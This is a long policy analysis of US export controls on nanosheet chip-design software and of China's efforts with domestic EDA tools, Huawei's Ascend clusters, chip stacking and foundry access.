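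Another line of research would change the channel material to "two-dimensional" semiconductors, which are only a few atoms thick. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) describes a Shanghai company, Yuanjiwei, that hopes to use them to match 5 nm chips by 2029 without EUV. Its pilot line puts it further along than a single laboratory device would, but it is aiming at a generation that TSMC brought to market in 2020.

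### Mining chips at Samsung, a phone chip at TSMC

Chinese companies have had gate-all-around chips made abroad. TechInsights' *Disruptive Event* links Samsung's 3 nm gate-all-around process to a chip in the Whatsminer, a bitcoin-mining machine from the Chinese company MicroBT. Press reports had already named Chinese mining companies among Samsung's first customers for the process.

The designers of the first mining chips could have used gate-all-around tools before 3D006 existed, so those chips are not evidence that Chinese designers could get licences for the software. Samsung started 3 nm production in June 2022, more than three months before 3D006 took effect, and engineers finish a layout well before production begins. Later versions of the chips may have needed a licence, but neither BIS nor the companies appear to have said whether anyone applied.

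A mining chip is also much easier to design than an AI accelerator. It repeats one small hashing circuit many times, needs no HBM and can keep working if some of the copies are faulty. A foundry with a new and unreliable process might well start with a mining-chip customer. Still, the mining chips show that Samsung was willing to take advanced Chinese orders, which makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies had no possible use for the software in 2022.

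Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor released in May 2025, is sometimes cited as a Chinese 3 nm chip. TSMC makes it with FinFETs, so Xiaomi did not need the design software controlled under 3D006. The chip also has about 19 billion transistors, below the 30 billion limit that foundries could then use to show that a chip was not a restricted accelerator.

TSMC had no nanosheet process in production when Xiaomi launched the chip, so the choice of FinFETs is not evidence that the software control was working. A better test would be whether Chinese phone chips fell behind when MediaTek and Qualcomm moved to 2 nm. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because a 2 nm design is expensive and the foundry rules have separately restricted most Chinese designers at 16 nm and below since November 2026.

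### Larger systems and more silicon

Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, its deputy chair, told the company's 2025 conference that China was likely to lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" (The Digital Insider, 2025, *Huawei announces new Ascend chips, to power world's most powerful clusters*).

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips to work on one task, where a comparable Nvidia rack links 72. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" with the 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had the full 384, together they would contain at least 384,000 chips, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Ascend production in 2025.

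The version for the Ascend 950 can have up to 8,192 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a demonstration system with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. Each chip has a peak of 2 quadrillion operations a second, so the system's peak is about 2 quintillion, which about 152 of Nvidia's B300s could match. Huawei says its own connection technology cuts the delay of each hop between chips from 2 microseconds to 200 nanoseconds.

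A large system loses some of this speed to communication. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips but can't with thousands, according to Epoch AI. Huawei instead groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have a fast connection, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that many other chips share.

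How much that matters depends on the work. Many current AI models consist of numerous "experts" and use only a few for each token. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores less, and the messages between chips are short. Huawei's design suits this well if its software keeps most of the traffic local. In some other kinds of training and use, the chips would spend more time waiting for data. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed for a proper comparison.

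The Ascend chips may already compete on memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would give each about 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. An operator whose work depends mostly on how fast chips read from memory might then accept using more of them, though it would need more space, electricity and optical links.

In its next-generation system, Huawei plans to use near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light right beside the processor. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that the system is meant for models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

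Huawei also plans to put more silicon in each chip. It expects performance to rise fourfold from the Ascend 950 to the 970, while N+4 should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. The remaining factor of 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2) has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies per package. Adding silicon in either way makes a package more expensive and more likely to fail.

Huawei's next step after that is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so that some of the long wires across the chip become short vertical connections. According to techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei is using it first in a 2026 phone chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

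Huawei is aiming for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting the transistors in all stacked layers. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that, by the same method, a 2026 AMD accelerator with a nanosheet die on top of a FinFET die reaches about 460 million. Stacking can bring Huawei closer to today's chips without the use of nanosheets, but its rivals can also stack theirs.

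### Lifting one restriction at a time

One way to separate the effects of the controls is to imagine the United States and its partners lifting only one of them. The following estimates are rough and assume that no government introduces new measures to compensate.

| Restriction lifted | Now | By about 2030 | Main remaining limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D006 only | Almost no change | A few companies with nanosheet experience, but little change in accelerators | Foundry rules, HBM, Entity List |
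| Foreign foundry limits only | Paused orders resume; new designs take well over a year | Accelerators with at least twice the transistor density, some perhaps with nanosheets | HBM, design software |
| Equipment limits only | Little change while factories order and install machines | Denser FinFET chips and more Chinese HBM | Time, design software |

#### Only the software control

Without 3D006, a Chinese company outside the Entity List could buy nanosheet design software for a chip to be made at a foreign foundry. It could use the software to train its engineers and perhaps to design a phone or car chip. But the foundry rules would still restrict the manufacture of fast accelerators and many smaller chips. By 2030 some of these companies would be better prepared for a change in the foundry rules, but this wouldn't put many more accelerators in Chinese data centres.

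#### Only the foundry limits

If foreign foundries could make any Chinese design, the orders that TSMC paused in November could resume almost immediately. Companies with ordinary FinFET tools could start designing for TSMC's 3 nm process, which is twice as dense as SMIC's N+3, and might have chips in 2028. Huawei would take longer, because it has no access to the American tools that TSMC certifies and would have to get its own tools approved.

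HBM would then limit how much the better chips helped. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Huawei produces about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it uses only Chinese HBM, because Nvidia has about 11 times as much usable HBM and gets about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If doubling transistor density let Huawei double its computing power per gigabyte, its output would rise to about 2 percent of Nvidia's. Chips as good as Nvidia's would raise it to about 9 percent.

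3D006 would also matter most in this case. By 2030 the best foreign processes will use nanosheets, and a designer restricted to FinFET tools would fall behind its competitors. The effect would depend on whether BIS approved licences for civil companies, as its policy suggests, or mostly refused them.

#### Only the equipment limits

Even if China could buy EUV machines now, SMIC would have to wait for them, install them and develop a process that uses them. Samsung began EUV production in late 2018 and took less than four years to reach nanosheets. TSMC took more than six. If SMIC began EUV production in 2028 and took as long as they did, it would reach nanosheets between about 2032 and 2034. It might go faster, because others have shown what works, but for most of the period up to 2030 it would be making better FinFET chips.

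Memory makers could also buy better machines, so this change would ease the HBM shortage as well as the limits on logic chips. That probably makes it the most valuable of the three to China by 2030, though it would do little at first. China's own machines are far behind. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five advanced DUV machines, for a 28 nm programme, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese EUV machines in production until after 2030.

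None of the three changes would lift the American restrictions on HBM itself, which may be holding back Huawei more than anything else in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling scenario suggests what lifting them would do. If Huawei received ten times as much smuggled HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents instead of just under 1 million, without needing a new transistor or design tool.

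### Decisive, redundant or counterproductive?

Huawei is making its 2026 accelerators on an improved 7 nm process, and the stricter rules on factories and foundries are enough to explain that. The clearest early statement of the view that the software control matters is TrendForce's 2022 forecast that China would feel the effect in 2025.

Huawei's phone chips also suggest that China can design advanced chips without American software. STEEL Team and colleagues point out that Huawei shipped several generations on SMIC's processes while cut off from Western tools. The team did find one possible sign of a handicap in the Kirin 9030, which uses only a single cell library, while TSMC's 6 nm process lets designers mix a compact library with a faster one. The team attributes this to SMIC's smaller customer base and to China's more limited design software. But the chip uses FinFETs, and Huawei is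 restricted by the Entity List, so this is evidence about broad software bans and not about 3D006.

The evidence better supports the view that the control is redundant for now. The December 2024 rule already restricts Chinese accelerators made in China, and the performance limits restrict those made abroad. The software control, 3D006, is decisive by itself only for a narrow group of companies, those outside the Entity List with a nanosheet chip that a foreign foundry may legally deliver. It might still have stopped some of them, since a company that dropped plans for a 2 nm chip because it expected licensing problems would leave no public record of the decision.

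A redundant control can still be useful as insurance. If Washington relaxed the foundry rules in a trade deal, as it did the rules on most design software in July 2025, 3D006 would still be in place. But anyone who defends the control this way is arguing about the future and accepts that it has had little effect so far.

STEEL Team and colleagues give some support to the third view, that software restrictions are counterproductive. They write that losing American tools forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to build their own, and that researchers at Peking University now have a prototype program for LogicFolding. But Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than three years when 3D006 took effect, and the 2025 restrictions gave every other Chinese designer a much stronger reason than 3D006 did to look for alternatives.

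## Can China replace the restricted tools?

China can replace some American design software for FinFET chips, but there appears to be no public evidence of a complete Chinese tool set for gate-all-around chips. Chinese companies sell software for most design steps but are weakest in digital layout, the step where gate-all-around transistors are hardest for the software to handle. Much of their newest work is on stacking chips, which would make the need for gate-all-around chips less urgent.

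### Tools for each step

A supplier that says its program "supports" 5 nm may mean only that the program can read a 5 nm cell library. A foundry's certification is better evidence, because the foundry has compared the program's results with its own data. A working test chip is better still, and the best evidence is a chip in volume production, because millions of copies have to run at the speed the software predicted.

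The public evidence for Chinese digital tools is mostly of the weaker kinds:

| Step | Chinese tools | Node | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating and testing the logic | UniVista, S2C, HyperSilicon | Mostly independent of the node | Products on sale |
| Synthesis and timing analysis | Programs from several companies | Not established for nanosheets | Company claims |
| Late changes to the logic | Easylogic ECO | 5 nm | Company claim, with nearly 100 customers |
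| Placement and routing | AmazeSys | Not stated | Company claim that Chinese chip designers have validated it |
| Extraction | GloryEX | Not stated | Reported use in a Huawei chip project |
| Power supply checks | GloryBolt | Not stated | Reported use in the same project |
| Layout checks | Argus | Not stated | Company claim |

The first steps of chip design depend least on the transistor, but China has gaps there too. Simulating a large processor in ordinary software is slow, so companies also use emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip in hardware. Cadence sells them for tests that could otherwise take weeks or months. In October 2026, Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, described emulation as a weak point in its product range, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026).

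Engineers use Easylogic ECO to fix logical mistakes they find after finishing most of a chip's layout. The repair needs to change few gates so that they can keep the rest. 证券时报网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026) reports that the program supports processes as advanced as 5 nm. TSMC and Samsung both use FinFETs at 5 nm, so the claim does not cover nanosheets.

Placement and routing is one of the two areas in which Siemens sells a separate gate-all-around product. The Chinese company X-Times offers AmazeSys, promoted as China's first fully home-grown placement and routing program. 陈 (2026), in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*, reports on a filing in which Empyrean says that well-known Chinese chip designers have validated X-Times' tools and that X-Times works closely with China's main foundries. Empyrean had an incentive to praise the software, because it was explaining to its shareholders why it had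 bought part of X-Times. It still concedes in the filing that Chinese placement and routing programs lag behind international ones.

The strongest evidence of Chinese capability is still Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, because it is in volume production. But outsiders don't know how much Chinese software Huawei used to design it, because its engineers could have used old copies of American software for some steps. In March 2023 Eric Xu said that Huawei and its Chinese partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nm and above. 14 nm is a FinFET node, and Samsung was already producing nanosheet chips by then.

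### Huawei's tool chain

Huawei and Phlexing, an EDA company based in Hangzhou, presented a linked set of Chinese design programs called Tao EDA at a forum in Beijing on November 24, 2026. The name refers to Huawei's "Tau Law", a plan to make chips faster by shortening the time signals spend travelling instead of shrinking transistors. Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, said the tool chain had worked on an actual chip project. TechNode reports that he called it the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain.

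Phlexing supplies two of the programs. GloryEX estimates the unwanted resistance and capacitance in a finished layout. GloryBolt checks the power supply for voltage dips, which can occur when many circuits switch at once and slow them down. Both are used in the final checks, for which foundries insist on software they trust. Other Chinese companies supply the rest of the tool chain, but news reports of the forum do not name them.

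Linking the programs is a real achievement, since an error in one tool can spoil the work of the next. Suppose a flow uses eight programs and each handles 95 percent of designs without a serious problem. If the problems are independent, the share of designs that get through the whole flow is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent

Each program can therefore look good by itself while a third of projects still run into trouble.

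Huawei and Phlexing do not appear to have disclosed the node of the test project, and the news reports do not mention gate-all-around transistors. The chip was most likely a FinFET design, because no Chinese foundry appears to make nanosheet chips. It is unclear whether anyone has manufactured it, or how its speed and power compare with what American tools would have achieved. Use on a real project is stronger evidence than a product brochure but weaker than a finished test chip, and the claim that the tools were used this way rests on the supplier's own statement.

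电子技术应用's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026) describes the tools as preparation for Huawei's next phone and server chips, and dates the partnership to 2019, the year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. At the same forum, Liu Yu, who designs Huawei's Kirin chips, said the company had substantially changed its design flow and solved eight major technical problems to bring its own chips back.

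The partners are still adding basic capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *国产芯片设计软件不再“各干各的”？* (2026), they began developing process design kits (PDKs) together in 2024, and added 27 product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026. They plan another 30 for 2027, nearly a third of the total of 94.

Money probably does not limit them. Huawei spent 192 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, about 145 times Empyrean's revenue, though only a small part of that can have gone to design software. Yet a month before the forum, Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for EDA, said that design tools were the biggest challenge for the Tau Law, according to 东方财富网's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026).

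### Empyrean's purchases

Empyrean, known in Chinese as 华大九天, sells complete tool sets for analogue, memory, radio and display circuits. It is weaker in digital design, which matters most for AI accelerators, and it has tried to fill the gaps by buying into other companies:

| Announced | Company | Speciality | Empyrean's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Xpeedic | Simulating packages and stacked chips | None; Empyrean dropped the takeover in July 2025 |
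| October 8, 2026 | X-Times | Placement and routing | 6.9%, for 149 million yuan |
| October 13, 2026 | HyperSilicon | Emulators and prototypes | 15.7% in total, after adding 150 million yuan and its shares in S2C |
| November 1, 2026 | Easy-Logic | Optimising and correcting logic | 73.9% in total, after paying 219 million yuan |

The deals give Empyrean different degrees of control. Easy-Logic would become a subsidiary, so Empyrean could build Easy-Logic's code into its own products, but the two sides had not yet signed the agreement when Empyrean announced it, according to 华大九天's *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026). Empyrean needs X-Times's layout software more, but its 6.9 percent stake in that company does not give it the same power over the software. 杳 (2026) argues in *华大九天的EDA拼图* that growing through such deals may help Empyrean catch up sooner but leaves it more dependent on outside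 companies to make the tools work together.

Easy-Logic is also very small. It had revenue of 32 million yuan in 2025 and lost 19 million. If all of its nearly 100 customers bought something that year, they spent an average of about 320,000 yuan ($45,000) each, which suggests that they use its tools alongside a larger supplier's.

Empyrean's abandoned purchase of Xpeedic was more ambitious. 集微网 (2025) reported that people in the industry called the planned combination China's version of Synopsys plus Ansys. Empyrean gave up the takeover on July 9, 2025, according to DoNews' *华大九天*, a week after the United States lifted its restrictions on most design software, though the timing may be a coincidence. Xpeedic has continued alone. Its October 2026 release includes a process design kit for stacked chips and a program that simulates optical and electrical signals together, according to 界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI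 for EDA走向平台化* (2026).

UniVista concentrates on testing the logic of digital chips and was preparing to go public in 2025. Primarius specialises in transistor models and circuit simulation. A foundry developing nanosheet transistors needs both, but they do not replace the software that 3D006 restricts.

### Revenue and market share

Empyrean's revenue rose 8.4 percent to 1.325 billion yuan (about $184 million) in 2025, according to its auditor, 大信会计师事务所 (2026). 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, expect China's EDA market to reach 22.2 billion yuan in 2026 and put its growth at 20 percent. That implies a market of about 18.5 billion yuan in 2025, which would give Empyrean a share of about 7 percent. Its true share may be lower, because some of its revenue comes from customers abroad. 集微网 put the combined share of all Chinese suppliers at less than 15 percent in early 2025.

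Empyrean spent 411 million yuan (about $60 million) on EDA research and development in the first half of 2026, or 73 percent of its revenue, according to 张 (2026) in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*. If Synopsys spends 30 percent of its revenue on research, it spends roughly $1.5 billion in six months, about 24 times as much. This somewhat overstates the gap in EDA spending, because Synopsys also develops circuit blocks and engineering software.

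### Why a working program is not enough

A new layout or extraction program needs data that only a foundry has, such as the thickness of every layer, how much the metal wires vary and which shapes tend to fail. The foundry gives this data to a few software suppliers under confidentiality agreements, and they adjust their programs until the predictions match measurements of real chips. Without the data, even an excellent algorithm makes wrong predictions about a real process.

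Chip designers also depend on hundreds of standard cells and on memory compilers, which are programs that generate blocks of on-chip memory in the sizes a designer specifies. AI accelerators use a lot of this memory to keep data close to their arithmetic units. In 2025 Cadence bought Arm's business in standard cells and memory compilers for advanced nodes at leading foundries, so an American EDA supplier now owns one of the main outside sources of both.

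Trust is harder to obtain than either. A foundry has little reason to spend its engineers' time certifying a tool that nobody uses, and designers avoid a tool that the foundry has not certified. Suppose a failed first version of an advanced chip costs $50 million in new masks and lost sales, and an unproven tool raises the chance of failure from 10 to 15 percent. The extra expected cost is

(0.15 − 0.10) × $50 million = $2.5 million

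A company that can buy the American tool should choose the Chinese one only if it saves more than that. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a cheaper program can be hard to sell even if it works nearly as well.

Suppliers also improve their tools by fixing faults that customers find. The three leading companies have thousands of customers, while Empyrean has just over 700 well-known customers across all its products. Rare faults appear only after a tool has been used on many designs, and Chinese tools have been used on far fewer advanced ones.

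### What a Chinese foundry could change

A foundry that wants Chinese tools to succeed can remove several of these obstacles by sharing its measurements early, letting the software supplier add test structures to its trial wafers, and certifying the tool before customers ask for it. SMIC has a strong motive to do this because American suppliers can no longer freely support advanced designs for its factories.

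A foundry can also make its process easier to design for by offering fewer kinds of cell and setting stricter layout rules, so that the software has fewer choices to get wrong. The single cell library in the Kirin 9030 may be an example. Chips designed this way are somewhat larger or slower than they could be with the same transistors.

Huawei's project follows this approach. TechNode describes Huawei coordinating chip designers, foundries and packaging companies around one real design. Huawei can also be the demanding first customer that a new tool usually lacks. Because it can't buy the American alternative, it accepts risks that other designers would not.

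For nanosheets, though, the foundry would need a nanosheet process. The laboratory transistors that the Chinese Academy of Sciences made in 2026 could supply data for early models, but not for whole circuits. Chinese suppliers could make faster progress by working with Samsung or TSMC, which might agree if Chinese customers wanted it. Both foundries now have fewer Chinese orders at advanced nodes, so they are probably less interested.

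### Stacking instead of nanosheets

Chinese EDA companies seem to be putting more public effort into stacked chips than into nanosheets. One reason is that Chinese foundries still depend on older lithography machines, as Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei's LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between bonded layers, can raise density without a new type of transistor.

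The software has to solve some new problems, including which gates to put on which layer, how to keep the clock in step across both, and how heat will escape from the middle of the stack. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, told 中国证券报 (2026) that the tools need a single underlying database for all layers, and that Empyrean had already unified its own data. He said customers had used its tools for stacked chips and had successfully sent designs to a foundry. This is stronger evidence than Empyrean offers for most of its digital tools, but it is the seller's own claim and doesn't specify the process node.

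Cao reports that in 2026 Empyrean also introduced Argus, a program that checks the layouts of stacked chips. Researchers at Peking University showed a prototype design tool for LogicFolding the day after Huawei announced its plan, so they had presumably already been working on it.

Stacking FinFET layers avoids 3D006 because the stack contains no gate-all-around transistors. It also lets Chinese suppliers compete in a newer field, where American companies have had less time to build up corrections and foundry data. But Cadence and its rivals also sell tools for stacked chips, and can combine them with nanosheet support.

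### Open-source software

American export rules generally do not apply to software published for anyone to download, so a Chinese company can use LibreLane, the free design flow that produced the eight-bit counter, and change its code.

The foundry data is again the problem. Foundries' free PDKs are for old processes, such as IHP's at 130 nm. GT2N, the open kit for a 2 nm nanosheet process, lets researchers test their algorithms, but a company cannot have a GT2N layout manufactured. A public project also can't include a foundry's confidential rules, so somebody has to add them in private.

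Open-source code is more useful as a starting point. A Chinese supplier could adapt a free placement program with SMIC's data, which would save years of basic programming. The algorithms may also have room to improve. Andrew Kahng, the University of California professor who led development of OpenROAD, the layout software inside LibreLane, said EDA and physical design could still get much better, mainly through machine learning, according to 虎嗅网's *5年后实现等效1.4纳米？* (2026).

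### Unlicensed copies

Export Compliance Daily reports that the semiconductor companies that raised piracy with BIS in 2022 also wanted officials to consider it when reviewing licence applications. Piracy could be a reason to approve a sale, since refusing it achieves less if the customer could get a pirated copy anyway. It could also be a reason to refuse, since one approved sale could supply many users in a country where pirated copies spread easily.

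Unlicensed software could help a foundry with its first experiments or a university with its teaching. But it is poorly suited to designing a commercial accelerator, because the user gets no support or updates and risks a lawsuit if it sells the chip abroad. It is unknown how much Chinese companies use unlicensed software at advanced nodes.

### AI as a substitute

AI agents can do some of the engineers' work, but they still need the restricted programs for layout and extraction. A model that writes RTL code helps at the design stage where the use of nanosheet transistors matters least.

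The more serious possibility is that AI will write the missing tools. Mentor Graphics once took years to rewrite its products, and coding agents could now do much of that programming far faster. They could also check some of the results without a foundry's help. For example, a program can prove that two netlists do the same thing, and an engineer can compare a fast extraction program with a slow field solver. Checking other results requires measurements from real chips, so AI will probably help China catch up in code sooner than in data and trust.

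Chinese suppliers are already adding AI to their products. Liu told 中国证券报 that six of the 11 tools Empyrean introduced in 2025 were AI-related products for hand-crafted circuits, and Xpeedic's October release included a platform for AI agents. The American companies are doing the same and have more data from past designs. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for automating the design flow, according to IT Home.

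Synopsys is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories that could produce similar tools for China. A model that operates Synopsys's programs would need those programs and their licence keys, so it would tie Chinese customers more closely to an American supplier. The restrictions on nanosheet tools and on advanced chips made in China would still apply. Over time, a Chinese laboratory could apply what it learned about automating chip design to Chinese tools, unless the contract prevented it.

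### Have the controls sped up Chinese development?

Huawei executive Eric Xu has publicly thanked the US government for making China's chip industry grow, according to *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026). Xu has reasons to say this whether or not it is true, because it makes Huawei look resilient and may encourage Washington to think its restrictions have failed.

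Restrictions can give Chinese suppliers customers and bug reports that they could not get in open competition. A designer that can buy proven American software avoids the $2.5 million risk in the earlier example. If that software is unavailable, the only alternative to a Chinese program is to make no chip, so even a mediocre program is worth trying. Phlexing's partnership with Huawei fits this pattern closely.

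China's government planned to develop domestic chip design tools long before 3D006. Members of Empyrean's founding team worked on Panda, a Chinese chip design system from around 1990, when CoCom still limited what China could buy. The national chip investment fund dates from 2014, and the five-year plan of March 2021 listed chip design tools among its research priorities, 17 months before BIS announced the control. Investors more than doubled Empyrean's share price on its first day of trading in July 2022, two weeks before the announcement.

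Empyrean would probably have made a loss in the first nine months of 2026 without state money. It received about 53 million yuan in government grants and reported a net profit of 27 million yuan. In December 2025 its board also accepted a loan from the state capital budget through its controlling shareholder, according to 华大九天's *第二届董事会第二十二次会议决议公告* (2025).

Sales figures offer a rough test of how fast customers switch to Chinese tools. Synopsys's revenue in China fell by $176 million in its 2025 financial year. Empyrean's total revenue rose by about 103 million yuan ($14 million) in 2025, equal to only 8 percent of Synopsys's decline. Some customers may have gone to other Chinese suppliers, and some may have kept using tools they had already installed. In the first nine months of 2026, Empyrean's revenue grew by 19 percent, about as fast as the whole market was forecast to grow, although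 its growth reached 30 percent in the third quarter. Any rush to Chinese software caused by the 2025 restrictions had not yet raised Empyrean's market share much.

Chinese replacements could still matter later, including outside China. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, suggests that South Korean companies might pay less for design tools but face stronger Chinese competitors.

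3D006 probably contributed little to Chinese designers' switch to domestic tools, because the Entity List and the 2025 restrictions gave them stronger reasons to switch. A Chinese company that built a nanosheet layout tool today would have no Chinese nanosheet foundry to calibrate it with.
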